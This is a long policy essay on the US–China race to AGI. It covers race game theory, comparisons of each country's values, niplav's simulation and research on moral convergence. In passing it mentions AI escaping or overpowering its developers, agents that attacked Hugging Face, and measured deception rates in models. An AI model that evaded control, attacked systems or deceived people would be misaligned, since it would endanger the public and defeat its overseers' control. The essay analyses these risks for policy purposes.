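The danger depends on what leaders believe, so it would remain even if Fearon were right about nuclear weapons. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past shifts in power and on nuclear proliferation, concludes that uncertainty could lead them to attack because they can't rule out the worst, or to hold back because they don't want to risk a war over a danger that may be distant or imaginary.

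### Two models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two identical countries. Each decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to race by paying less attention to risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of building it. If only one races, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either races, both countries' payoffs drop by *c*, which represents the danger of catastrophe.

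When the other country holds back, racing is worthwhile if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by improving its chance of coming first. The result therefore depends on how bad it is to come second. The table shows each country's expected payoff when *A* is 10, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 1:

| | Second place is worth 2 | Second place is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
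| Both hold back | 6 | 9 |
| Racing alone | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Holding back alone | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Both race | 5 | 8 |

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when second place is worth 2, but if it is worth 8, a country that trusts its rival to hold back should also hold back, even though the danger of catastrophe is the same. So if nuclear weapons or slow adoption would protect the loser, the two governments may need only trust and good information, rather than a treaty with heavy penalties.

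Even then, a country should race if it expects its rival to. This follows from the model's questionable assumption that two racing countries are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer added more than 2.4 to the loss in the first column, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their model's limits. They also assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks, which is clearly not true of the United States and China.

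In a second version, AGI might arrive in any round, and the countries earn something from ordinary progress while they wait. Each threatens to race forever if the other races once. Suppose that, compared with a round in which both race, each country earns 0.2 more if both hold back and 1 more if it races alone. With the other numbers from the first column, the threat restrains both countries if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 50%. Restraint is therefore harder to maintain when AGI seems close, which is also when governments are most likely to pay attention.

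Root reaches bleaker results in his June 2026 paper. In his first model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. He then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of striking first, and each addition makes the rivalry worse.

The two papers differ on repetition. The threat of future punishment generally works only if the threatened country expects its rival to be able to carry it out, and a wonder weapon could remove that ability. In both papers, though, a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible. Root thinks such a danger could lead both countries to support nonproliferation.

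### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* models how a race could make a catastrophe more likely. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0, where disaster is certain, and 1, where it is impossible. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival.

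Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by *L*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − *L*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *L* to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will choose to win if the first value is higher, which happens when *s* is above *L*/*e*. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore *L*/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity *e*.

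With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25, so there is a 75% chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces this to 50%. The model supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead allows more caution, but it also implies that a government can lose the safety its lead provides by making its rival more hostile.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that giving teams better information about one another's abilities can too. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to get ahead. Inspections that reveal a rival's progress without limiting it could therefore make an accident more likely.

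Sarah Kreps argues in a collection from Perry World House and RAND that openness would make war less likely. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Openness might also encourage corner-cutting, even if it prevents a war. In the same collection, Miles Brundage disagrees with Kreps about speed because he thinks competition is already making companies careless about safety and security.

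Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* combines the dangers of war and of losing control into an argument against racing to superintelligence. They start from the assumption that makes the race attractive, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If so, rivals who know it have good reason to attack before the race ends. An AI that could overpower a rival's military could also overpower its developers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to threaten democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma", shown in the second column of the table above. Each prefers joint restraint to racing but may race because it doesn't trust the other to hold back.

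The argument is strongest on war, because rivals fear the advantage itself. It is weaker on control, because a very powerful AI might still be reliably obedient. Someone who believes this can accept the danger of war and still think the race is worth it. But someone who dismisses the danger of war because they think superintelligence wouldn't be decisive also gives up the main reason to race.

### Whether developers use a lead for caution

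The claim that a leader has time to be careful is useful only if leaders are careful. In 2026, leading American developers took some precautions, but late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while American companies were ahead of China. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, about a fifth of the American lead.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so each company has a much smaller lead (*L* in Armstrong's model) than the country does. This may be why Amodei asked companies to agree on limits to the pace of progress and proposed a legal waiting period. If the same rules bind all American developers, each can use the national lead without worrying that a domestic competitor will overtake it.

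That lead may still not be long enough. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, which is more than the current gap. American companies could take that long and stay ahead only if China slowed down too, either by agreement or because its labs had less American work to follow.

Smaller precautions cost much less. Astral Codex Ten estimates that rules on disclosure, testing and whistleblowers add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that independent audits and chip tracking might add another 1%. Together, these would shrink a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times. Some of the rules might help the leader, since better security at data centres keeps out Chinese spies and chip tracking makes smuggling harder. A developer can't use the race as an excuse to skip precautions this cheap, though they might not be enough to control a superintelligence.

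An accident can also slow a racing company down. Abraham and colleagues mention that minor accidents might cause a public backlash and reduce the advantage of going fast. Something similar happened after the attack on Hugging Face, when the heads of several leading companies supported Amodei's call to slow down. If developers expect that reaction, they have a selfish reason to be careful, at least about accidents the public will notice.

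### Findings that would change the odds

Winning safely means avoiding war, keeping control of the AI and gaining a lead that is really decisive. These are connected, so good news about one may be bad news about another. Here are two scenarios with invented numbers, both of which assume that the United States stays ahead:

| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding war | 98% | 85% |
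| Chance of keeping control | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that the lead is decisive | 20% | 80% |
| Safe victory | 16% | 34% |
| Safe balance of power | 63% | 8.5% |
| War or loss of control | 22% | 57.5% |

Fast progress doubles the chance of a safe victory but more than doubles the chance of a catastrophe. A government should welcome fast progress only if it values victory much more than a balance of power.

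Several findings would help show which scenario is closer to the truth. If the gap between American and Chinese models grew steadily as AI took over more research, a decisive lead would look more likely, and so would an attack by a frightened rival. If the best AI still couldn't find submarines reliably, both would look less likely. If China put most of its chips into a single AGI project, the United States would be less likely to win and under more pressure to cut corners.

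Reliable methods for controlling advanced AI would do the most to improve the odds of a safe victory. But they would also reduce the shared danger that makes cooperation possible in both RAND models. In Abraham and colleagues' model, if second place is worth 2 and the harm from racing is 3, each country should hold back as long as the other does. If better control cuts that harm to 1, each should race. A safety breakthrough could therefore make governments more eager to race unless they had already agreed on limits.

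## How much worse a rival's AGI-shaped future would be

A government that can control its AI still has to decide how much danger to accept to keep a rival from winning. That depends on *r*, the value of the rival's victory compared with its own. The earlier calculations used made-up values for *r*, but a few people have tried to estimate it for the United States and China.

Nearly everyone who has estimated this writes from the Western side, mostly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and some admit they know much less about China than about the United States. Their numbers are guesses, so their reasons matter more. It helps to ask separately how people would live in a future led by each country, how far that future would fall short of the best possible one, and which country would be more likely to avoid an AI catastrophe.

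In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) complains that people like Aschenbrenner and Amodei treat it as an axiom that an American AGI would be better than a Chinese one. He is neither American nor Chinese, and asks what his life would be like as a non-citizen under each system.

### How people would live

One utilitarian wants the United States to win but expects people in a future run by the Chinese Communist Party to live fairly well on average. Governments repress people partly because they fear losing power. If everyone knew that superintelligent AI had made revolt impossible, the party might tolerate protest and stop only serious violence. AI might also make central planning work well enough to avoid another Great Leap Forward, Mao's programme that led to one of the deadliest famines in history. Persecuted minorities would be a tiny part of a population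 of trillions, because the party would have assimilated them or left them out when it settled space.

This forecast depends heavily on adding up welfare, as its point about minorities shows. The disappearance of Uyghur or Tibetan culture counts as a small loss once it is over. Someone who thinks people have rights regardless of total welfare, or who values diversity for its own sake, would judge this future much more harshly.

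The point about repression is doubtful even for a utilitarian. Entrenched regimes have rarely relaxed their control, as the forecast's author concedes, and freedom of speech is worth less if speaking can't change anything. The party might also use AI to enforce loyalty simply because doing so had become easy.

China's economic record supports some optimism. In the late 1970s its income per person was a fraction of the average in sub-Saharan Africa, and it has since nearly eliminated child malnutrition. But South Korea and Taiwan also grew very fast, and both became democracies, so the record doesn't show that people needed Communist Party rule to escape poverty. Taiwan's example also suggests that the worry should be about the party's system of government rather than Chinese culture.

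*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an essay on how fanatical movements could shape the far future, makes a similar comparison between North Korea and South Korea, where people are now more than 20 times richer. It describes today's Chinese Communist Party as pragmatic technocrats who abandoned Mao's fanaticism long ago but still enforce ideological conformity, and it doesn't put China in the same class as North Korea.

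It is less clear who would share in the wealth. In the replies to Tomás B., one person expects China to distribute it more equally, because the gains from American productivity growth have gone mostly to the very rich for about 50 years. Another answers that Xi has campaigned for "common prosperity" but opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that in recessions he has preferred supporting strategic industries to supporting consumers. If AI put most Americans out of work, they could vote for a very different economic system within a few years, which is an advantage over China if elections still decide who governs.

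Voting wouldn't help Tomás B., though, or anyone else outside the United States. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, 30% to other authoritarian ones and less than 3% to democracies. In the paper's forum discussion, a Chinese-Indonesian sociologist points to the killing of between 500,000 and 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. Figures sorted by type of regime can easily leave out a democracy's role in killings abroad.

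One of the essay's authors replies that such crimes violated liberal principles, and that a free press, courts and elections help democracies admit and correct them. Another commenter objects that Marxists also blame communist crimes on leaders who betrayed the theory. The reply is stronger than that comparison suggests, because courts and newspapers are working institutions as well as ideals, and the United States did eventually declassify its documents, though too late for the Indonesians who died. Foreigners in an American-led future might have to rely on the same slow correction while far more powerful technology was already in use.

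China has fought fewer wars than the United States in recent decades. *About the US vs. China argument*, a LessWrong discussion, raises the question of whether this reflects a more peaceful culture or only less power. The record can't settle this, and if China has been constrained by having less power, a decisive strategic advantage would remove that constraint.

Chinese assessments of an American-led future are much scarcer in this debate. The Global Times objects to American hegemony but doesn't describe how people would live under it. A commenter from Hong Kong who now lives in Britain comes closer, worrying that American corporations would resist the taxes needed to support people without work, whereas China has limited the power of billionaires before. But the commenter also thinks ethnic nationalism is a greater risk in China, so this one person's views don't clearly favor either country.

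### A survey about eternal punishment

A high average could hide a small number of people whose lives were unbearable. One reply to the utilitarian forecast suggested that this danger might be greater in the West, where more people believe in eternal divine punishment. A survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives some reason to doubt that.

The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept the answers of the 1,084 who passed their checks. One question asked whether people should create hell if it didn't exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Two others asked whether the world should have a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever, and whether the respondent would create one.

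To count as consistently endorsing the creation of hell, respondents had to agree with one of these statements, choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserved eternal, unbearable pain. By this measure, 11 to 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan endorsed creating hell, compared with 19 to 25% in China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. One of the researchers puts the figures across the three questions at about 16 to 19% for China and 10 to 14% for the United States.

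The comparison between countries is shaky. The researchers recruited their main American and British samples through one online platform, Prolific, and the others through another, Positly, so apparent differences between countries could come from the platforms. Neither platform provides a representative sample. Many people also answered inconsistently. Before the researchers combined the questions, 51 to 57% of respondents in the four Positly countries agreed with creating hell, compared with 18 to 20% in the American and British samples.

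A critic noticed that in the unfiltered data, a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. Among those who passed the checks, a quarter put the figure at 10% or more. The critic argued that if so many Chinese respondents had answered carelessly, the remaining answers were probably less reliable too. One of the researchers replied that random answers would rarely meet all the conditions, and that the main result was similar without the filters.

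A rough calculation supports this reply. Someone answering at random would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with the statement about hell and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever", and would almost always put the slider at 1% or more. Only about 4% of such people would count as consistent endorsers, so random answers should *lower* the Chinese figure. But careless people don't always answer at random. Some may have reacted to the words "evil people" with strong disapproval and chosen the harshest answer each time.

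The survey is therefore weak evidence that extreme punishment is more popular in China. It is somewhat better evidence that a minority in both countries would say yes to such punishment, though saying yes in a survey is very different from building a hell.

### What a comfortable future could leave out

The utilitarian who expects high average welfare under Chinese rule also expects that such a future would lose most of its potential value. The best futures may depend on moral ideas that nobody has had yet or that few people accept. In recent centuries people have given more weight to the interests of women, minorities and animals, and the same utilitarian believes that most of these changes began in the West. A society with many independent thinkers and free argument would be more likely to make further changes of this kind than one guided by official doctrine.

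This argument could matter a great deal if the future contained vast numbers of digital minds. A government that wrongly decided they couldn't suffer could cause enormous harm while its human citizens lived comfortably. A society in which people could challenge that decision would be more likely to correct it.

Some of the evidence for a Western advantage is weaker. In one comparison of 24 countries, Americans gave 1.44% of GDP to charity and China came last at 0.03%, but the role of charity varies with a country's economy and welfare system. The author also counts the greater popularity of utilitarianism and effective altruism in the West as an advantage. This is nearly circular, because it judges a country by how many of its people already share the author's values. The United States also has factory farms, even though these philosophies are more popular there.

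Pluralism also has risks. Another commenter is torn, and may slightly prefer a future led by the Chinese Communist Party despite their family's history with it. They fear, among other things, that Western subcultures could break away with vast computing power and live by their own rules. Some might make moral discoveries, but others might torture digital minds with no outsider able to stop them. A pluralistic future would need a few rules that applied everywhere, which is hard to reconcile with full independence for each community.

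How much a loss of moral progress lowers *r* depends on value curvature. Suppose an American-led future has a 10% chance of becoming close to the best possible one, a Chinese-led future has a 2% chance, and both are otherwise comfortable but ordinary. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Value of an ordinary future | American-led future | Chinese-led future | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear view | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.021 | 0.21 |
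| Bounded view with a low ceiling | 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.951 | nearly 1 |

Two people can therefore agree about what China would do and still disagree about how much it matters who wins. For the person with the linear view, a Chinese win would lose four-fifths of the expected value, while for the other it would lose almost none.

Even on the linear view, the American-led future in this example misses about 90% of what is possible. Raising its chance of a near-best outcome from 10% to 20% would be worth more than the whole difference between the two countries' futures. Someone who cares about moral progress might therefore do more good by improving how the winner makes decisions than by changing who wins, even if the United States would do better.

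### Which country would be more careful

Neither country's values will matter much if nobody controls the AI. People who favour an American lead point out that most research on AI misalignment has come from the West. In the replies to Tomás B., one person asks where China's equivalents are of the American and British government AI safety institutes, of independent evaluators, and of employees who resign over safety. Another cites a May 2024 report by Concordia AI as evidence that Chinese experts do discuss these dangers, sometimes including human extinction, though much less prominently. The report was a year old when it was cited, and the field changes quickly.

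Secrecy is another reason to worry about China. If an AI system there nearly escaped, officials might suppress the news, as they suppressed information about the origins of COVID-19. Other countries would then miss a warning that might have persuaded them to slow down. American companies keep secrets too, but journalists, courts and former employees have more opportunities to expose them.

In June 2026, a Western sceptic of the race argued that the party's worst trait, its overriding concern with staying in power, is a reason to trust it. A data centre full of brilliant minds that might not obey would threaten that power, so the party might watch AI closely and stop a dangerous project sooner than an American government, which is reluctant to interfere with private companies. This argument should be most persuasive to people who distrust the party's motives.

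The sceptic offers three pieces of evidence. China was turning down Nvidia's H200 chips even though the United States had agreed to sell them. The Chinese government was publicising court rulings that protected workers from being replaced by AI, which makes AI less profitable. And private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. Even with Chinese government funding added, at the sceptic's highest figure of $56 billion, the Chinese total is only about a quarter of American private investment.

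China's refusal of American chips and its court rulings about jobs show that it has priorities other than reaching AGI first, which fits CNAS's account. But neither shows that the party fears losing control of AI. Refusing the chips helps China build its own chip industry, which could make it a stronger competitor later.

Even a party that feared losing control would need to hear about problems in time. The sceptic recalls Chernobyl and worries that officials placed inside AI companies would hide bad news to protect their careers. A Chinese employee who discovered a dangerous model would have to report it to the party rather than the public, and hope that someone there wanted to know. The party would also have no selfish reason to stop if an AI obeyed it but endangered everyone else.

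Later events complicate the sceptic's claim that American labs had never slowed down. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed a training run, and the heads of several companies wanted more restraint than President Trump did. China's Communist Party could impose restraint, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it would.

Another theory is that Chinese censorship makes models dangerous, because training them to avoid the truth about politics might make them better at lying. The sceptic found no evidence for this. In one comparison of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had a deception rate of 14.5%, while two OpenAI models had rates of 47% and 59%. The comparison covers too few models to show that Chinese models are less deceptive, but it is a reason not to assume they are more so.

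China's position in the race may matter more than its culture. Because the United States is ahead, a Chinese victory would probably be narrow, and both countries would have cut corners along the way. An American victory could come with a larger lead, which would give developers more time for safety work if they chose to use it. A Chinese victory would therefore be more dangerous even if Chinese and American engineers were equally careful.

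Governments rarely get to choose which country builds AGI. One reply to Tomás B. suggests that the more realistic choice is between having China 6 to 12 months behind when the United States reaches AGI and having it 3 to 6 months behind. Suppose that a Chinese victory would be worth 0.2 and an American one 1, and that stricter chip controls would move two percentage points of probability from a Chinese victory to an American one. The controls would then be worth 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. If the average future without a catastrophe is worth 0.8, a two-point rise in the chance of catastrophe would cancel that benefit. Even someone who dreads a Chinese victory should therefore ask how much each policy changes the odds.

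### A simulation from 2024

niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, tried to combine the questions about value and catastrophe in a simulation. The post, from July 2024, compares a race between the United States and China with a world where the United States stops and China builds transformative AI alone. It also considers a multinational project. The average inputs were:

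| Who builds the AI | Value without a catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational project | 1 | 2% | 0.98 |
| United States, in a race | 0.95 | 10% | 0.86 |
| China, in a race | 0.80 | 20% | 0.64 |
| China, without a race | 0.85 | 15% | 0.72 |

niplav found, unexpectedly, that racing came out slightly ahead, at 0.754 compared with 0.722. A 10% chance of persuading China to join a multinational project wasn't enough to make up the difference, but a 20% chance was. Those were the only two chances tested. On these averages, the break-even point is about 13%.

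niplav sets the value of a Chinese-led future as high as 0.80 partly because extinction would be very bad, Xi seems less malevolent than the worst dictators, and ordinary life in China seems tolerable for most people, with the persecution of the Uyghurs a glaring exception. niplav also estimates a 35% chance that the Americans in charge of the AI would ignore the public and seize power.

The number compares a Chinese-led future with one led by a multinational project, not with the best possible future, and niplav expects nearly all governments to do poorly by that standard. A future worth 0.80 on this scale could therefore still lose most possible value. The simulation also draws each future's value from a bell curve around its average. This rules out a small chance of a future thousands of times better than the rest, a chance that might be most of what matters on a linear view.

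With the spreads niplav chose for the bell curves, about 5% of the Chinese-led futures that follow a race are worse than extinction, compared with less than 0.01% of the American-led ones. niplav doesn't offer much evidence for such a large difference.

For futures without a catastrophe, the inputs imply an *r* of 0.80 divided by 0.95, or about 0.84. At the odds used in the earlier model, a government with this *r* would rather give its rival everything than race, if the handover were safe. Racing does better in niplav's simulation because giving way still leaves a 15% chance that China causes a catastrophe by itself.

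That makes the result sensitive to how much safer China would be without a race. niplav assumes that ending the race would cut China's risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. If the risk fell to 11%, racing and stopping would be about equally good. Racing would also lose its advantage if the chance of catastrophe in an American victory were 16% instead of the model's 10%. niplav's own estimate of that chance is about 55%, though anyone using it would presumably raise the risks for China too.

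One reader objected that the model underweights the main reason to avoid a race, which is that racing rewards whoever spends least on safety. Another pointed out that the model omits the prisoner's dilemma, even though each government's choice can affect the other's. niplav regretted the omission but didn't know how to quantify this effect.

Some readers also thought niplav had compared the wrong options. Few supporters of a pause want the United States to stop while China continues. Most would ask both countries to stop, with the United States competing until China agreed. Using niplav's averages, a 10% chance of moving from the race to a multinational project would then add about 0.02 to the value of racing, and any chance of success would make negotiating worthwhile, as long as the negotiations didn't make the race more dangerous.

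The post assumed that China was about a year behind and that the median arrival of American transformative AI was around 2037. Both assumptions now look dated, since ChinaTalk estimates a smaller gap and the AI Futures Project an earlier date, but they affect the result mainly by changing the odds of who wins. The averages imply that the United States wins only a little more than half the time. If it won nine times in ten, racing would be worth about 0.83. Better American odds could therefore strengthen niplav's conclusion, but a more pessimistic view of safety could reverse it.

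### If leaders' values decide

Many arguments for an American-led future appeal to the values of Americans, who give to charity, argue freely and can remove bad governments. Comparisons with China often contrast these citizens with the actions of Xi and his party. One reply to Tomás B. objects to this comparison because an American AGI might follow the president rather than the public.

Democratic decline makes it more plausible that a president or a company would seize control of AGI. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that several global indices of democracy have fallen since the mid-2000s, and that Freedom House's 2025 report recorded the 19th consecutive year of decline in global freedom. In the United States, the essay describes growing polarisation, falling trust in institutions, and parties that treat each election as a matter of survival. These trends make it hard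 to assume that the probability of such a seizure is close to zero, though they don't show what it is.

Even a 1% chance of collapse each year would give American democracy only about a 50% chance of surviving for 69 years. China's government could also fall or liberalise in that time. How much worse a future shaped by China's AGI would be therefore depends partly on which of these changes would be harder to undo.

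If leaders decide, the question of how people would live becomes harder to answer from national averages. The answer would depend on whether the people in charge were kind, and perhaps on who happened to hold office when AGI arrived. A utilitarian might still expect high average welfare under a secure and reasonably decent ruler in either country. Elections would give the United States an advantage only if AGI arrived slowly enough for voters to replace a bad leader before power became locked in.

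The case about moral progress is weakened more, because free debate does little good if nobody in power listens. In the earlier example, an American-led future had a 10% chance of becoming close to the best possible one, and a Chinese-led future had a 2% chance. Suppose there is a 35% chance that American leaders seize power, and that a seizure would reduce the American chance to 2% as well. The overall American chance would then be about 7%, and *r* on the linear view would rise from 0.21 to 0.29. The United States would keep a large advantage unless a seizure of power were much more likely than 35%.

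Giving leaders more control could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. The sceptic's argument about the party would apply to an American ruler too, since anyone with great power has a reason to fear an AI that won't obey. But a ruler who punished bad news would be less likely to hear about such an AI, and America's advantage in openness would shrink.

niplav's result could reverse. If an American victory were worth only as much as a Chinese one after a race (0.80 instead of 0.95), racing would be worth 0.68, less than the 0.72 from letting China build the AI alone. For racing to come out ahead, an American-led future has to be worth at least about 0.88. niplav's 0.95 already allows for some chance that leaders would ignore the public, so the question is whether it allows for enough.

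The survey's figures suggest that sharing power among several people could reduce the danger far more than having the United States hold it instead of China. Suppose that 12% of Americans and 17.5% of Chinese people really would create eternal punishment, and that each country's leaders were drawn at random from its population. The chance that a single ruler would support it would then be 12% in the United States and 17.5% in China. If a committee of seven decided by majority vote, the chance of approval would fall to about 0.5% in the United States and 2% in China.

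Real leaders choose colleagues who agree with them, and people who seek absolute power may be crueller than average. The survey found a modest correlation (0.25) between sadism and wanting to create hell. A committee of loyal followers might therefore offer little protection. To be effective, it would have to include people who could refuse the leader without losing their positions, and both countries would need to ensure this before anyone in either country controlled AGI.

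## Whether different societies' values would converge

Americans and Chinese people might want more similar futures if both had long enough to think about what they value. If they would end up with the same values, and those values were right, it would matter much less which country won the race to AGI. If their values would instead become more different, each country would have a lasting reason to want control.

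In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill examine how likely it is that people's values would converge in a way that is widespread, accurate, and motivating. Most people with power would have to agree, be right about what makes a future good, and act on it. An official who works for national greatness or for liberty, and believes this is best, meets the last condition only if she would change course on learning that something else was better.

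MacAskill and Moorhouse first ask what would happen under reasonably good conditions, in which humanity survives, no early decision locks in a worse future, and false ideas that spread easily don't take over. If convergence were likely under those conditions, even a worldwide dictatorship might turn out well, because the dictator would eventually work out what was best and do it. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that a surprising number of people believe something like this, including some who doubt that there are moral facts. He and Moorhouse think such convergence is unlikely.

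### Agreement and progress so far

Much present disagreement is about facts. For example, two people may argue about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better information could settle their dispute. But agreement on goods such as health and wealth is weak evidence of shared aims, because they help with almost any aim.

People also agree because they can suffer for disagreeing. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a religious duty until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval is sincere, but it began with pressure rather than argument. A state whose AI made it self-sufficient would have less reason to conform to others' standards, so this source of agreement could weaken just as states became more powerful.

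Forethought compares reflection to two people walking from the same spot, which can be modelled mathematically. If each view moves in random steps, the distance between two views grows with the square root of the number of steps, so reflecting 100 times as long leaves them about ten times as far apart. After 10,000 steps they would typically be about 141 step-lengths apart. If both views also moved 1% of the way towards a common point after each step, the gap would instead settle at about 10 step-lengths, however long they continued. Even a weak pull would therefore stop the views from drifting ever further apart, so the main disagreement is about whether anything pulls people's values together.

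Moral progress might be a sign that different societies' values tend to converge. Over the last few centuries, many societies have turned against slavery and come to support democracy and the equality of women, and most non-democracies now at least pretend to be democratic. If these changes happened because people became wiser and better educated, the trend could continue.

There are other explanations, though. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. Industrial economies may reward tolerance and individual freedom, in which case the trend could end once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have become more alike because that makes trade easier and war less likely.

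People are also poor judges of whether history has moved in the right direction, since it shaped their own values. Moorhouse and MacAskill, borrowing an image from Douglas Hofstadter, compare them to someone on a beach at sunset who marvels that the line of light on the water points straight at her. By other standards, the record is mixed. A total utilitarian, who thinks more happy lives make the world better, might regret that American families became smaller, because the US would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they slaughtered over 70 billion land animals a year.

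### What superintelligent advice and wealth would change

AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and point out contradictions that people would accept as errors. Forethought imagines each person running billions of simulations of themselves, each reflecting for the equivalent of millions of years. If moral disagreement persists mainly because ethics is too hard for human brains, such help could resolve a lot of it.

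But people would have to want the answer. Politicians choose advisers who help them act on their views, and they seldom ask whether those views are mistaken. The Chinese government could tell its AI to take the party's leadership for granted, and the US government could tell its own to take American primacy for granted. Both might get excellent advice without their values converging at all. Even an honest argument may not persuade anyone in the time available. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the difficulty to that of explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

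Wealth could help if people's selfish wants are easier to satisfy than their altruistic ones. Someone who spent $1 million a year on herself and gave away the rest would give away 99.9% of a $1 billion income. However, actual billionaires give far less, and spending on a cause does not show that the cause is good.

Patient people might come to own most of the world's wealth because they save more, and people who care about future generations have a reason to be patient. But a group that started with 1% of the world's wealth, and whose wealth grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, would need about 460 years to own half of it. AGI could force the most important decisions long before then. A patient group might also be selfish or wrong.

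### Whether there are moral facts to find

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. This view offers more hope of convergence, because the truth could guide reflection that would otherwise go in random directions. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the correct view, if there is one, would seem strange or even alien to most people, who might therefore not act on it.

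Philosophers disagree about whether a moral belief always brings some motivation to act on it. If it does, people may avoid learning what would oblige them to give up things they want, as some avoid being lectured about charity. A government could stop asking its AI moral questions if the answers began to cast doubt on the state's founding ideology. If moral belief doesn't bring motivation, everyone might learn the moral truth and still act as before.

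Antirealists deny that there are objective facts about value. Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, which in one form holds that the best outcome is whatever you would prefer after an ideal process of reflection. On this view, there is no single right way to reflect. People would differ in how much they trusted their first intuitions, how much they cared about simplicity, and how far they were willing to move from their starting views.

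For their values to converge, societies would have to agree on many separate questions. Even two people who both become classical utilitarians still have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has had yet, and on which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If two people had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 such questions, they would have only about a 12% chance of agreeing on all of them. If small differences can lose most of the value, as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe, agreeing on 18 of the 20 might not help much.

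Some readers replied that even after reflection, they would want other people to get what they want, especially people like themselves. This preference would reduce the need for convergence, and many citizens feel something similar about their country. Forethought answers that reflection could change everyone so much that this hope is like a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be a best friend forever. That answer is fair for people who have reflected for the equivalent of millions of years, but it is less convincing for a citizen who cares about her compatriots now and would be happy for them to become whatever they choose.

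### What surveys show about world values

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers to 40 of its questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the answers within each country, and measured how far apart the averages were in each round of the survey. The averages grew further apart on 27 of the 40 questions.

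Countries' values moved furthest apart on questions about tolerance and obedience. The spread between countries rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% on euthanasia. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who called obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. On the questions where countries diverged most, rich Western countries generally became more permissive, while Asia and Africa changed little.

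Jackson and Medvedev also found that the divergence slowed. Among 33 countries with data from each decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but not significantly further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Neighbouring countries became more alike. A different set of questions might give a different result, and the survey covers only the last decade of the Cold War and the period since.

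Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, estimates that the spread across the 40 questions increased by 28% overall. He suggests that wealth sometimes gives people the means to live by values they already had. Between 2000 and about 2020, for example, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong. The share of people who called responsibility an important quality in children rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong, but fell slightly in Canada.

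Talhelm sees the same pattern within China. Growing rice required farmers to share irrigation and labour, and the old rice regions are still more collectivist than the wheat regions, by measures such as how many people live alone or in three-generation households. Between 1982 and 2020, income per person rose about a hundredfold, yet the correlation between rice farming and collectivism grew from 0.18 to 0.38. China has only about 30 provinces, so some of that increase could be due to chance. If this is right, abundance from AGI might increase differences between the United States and China, and within each of them.

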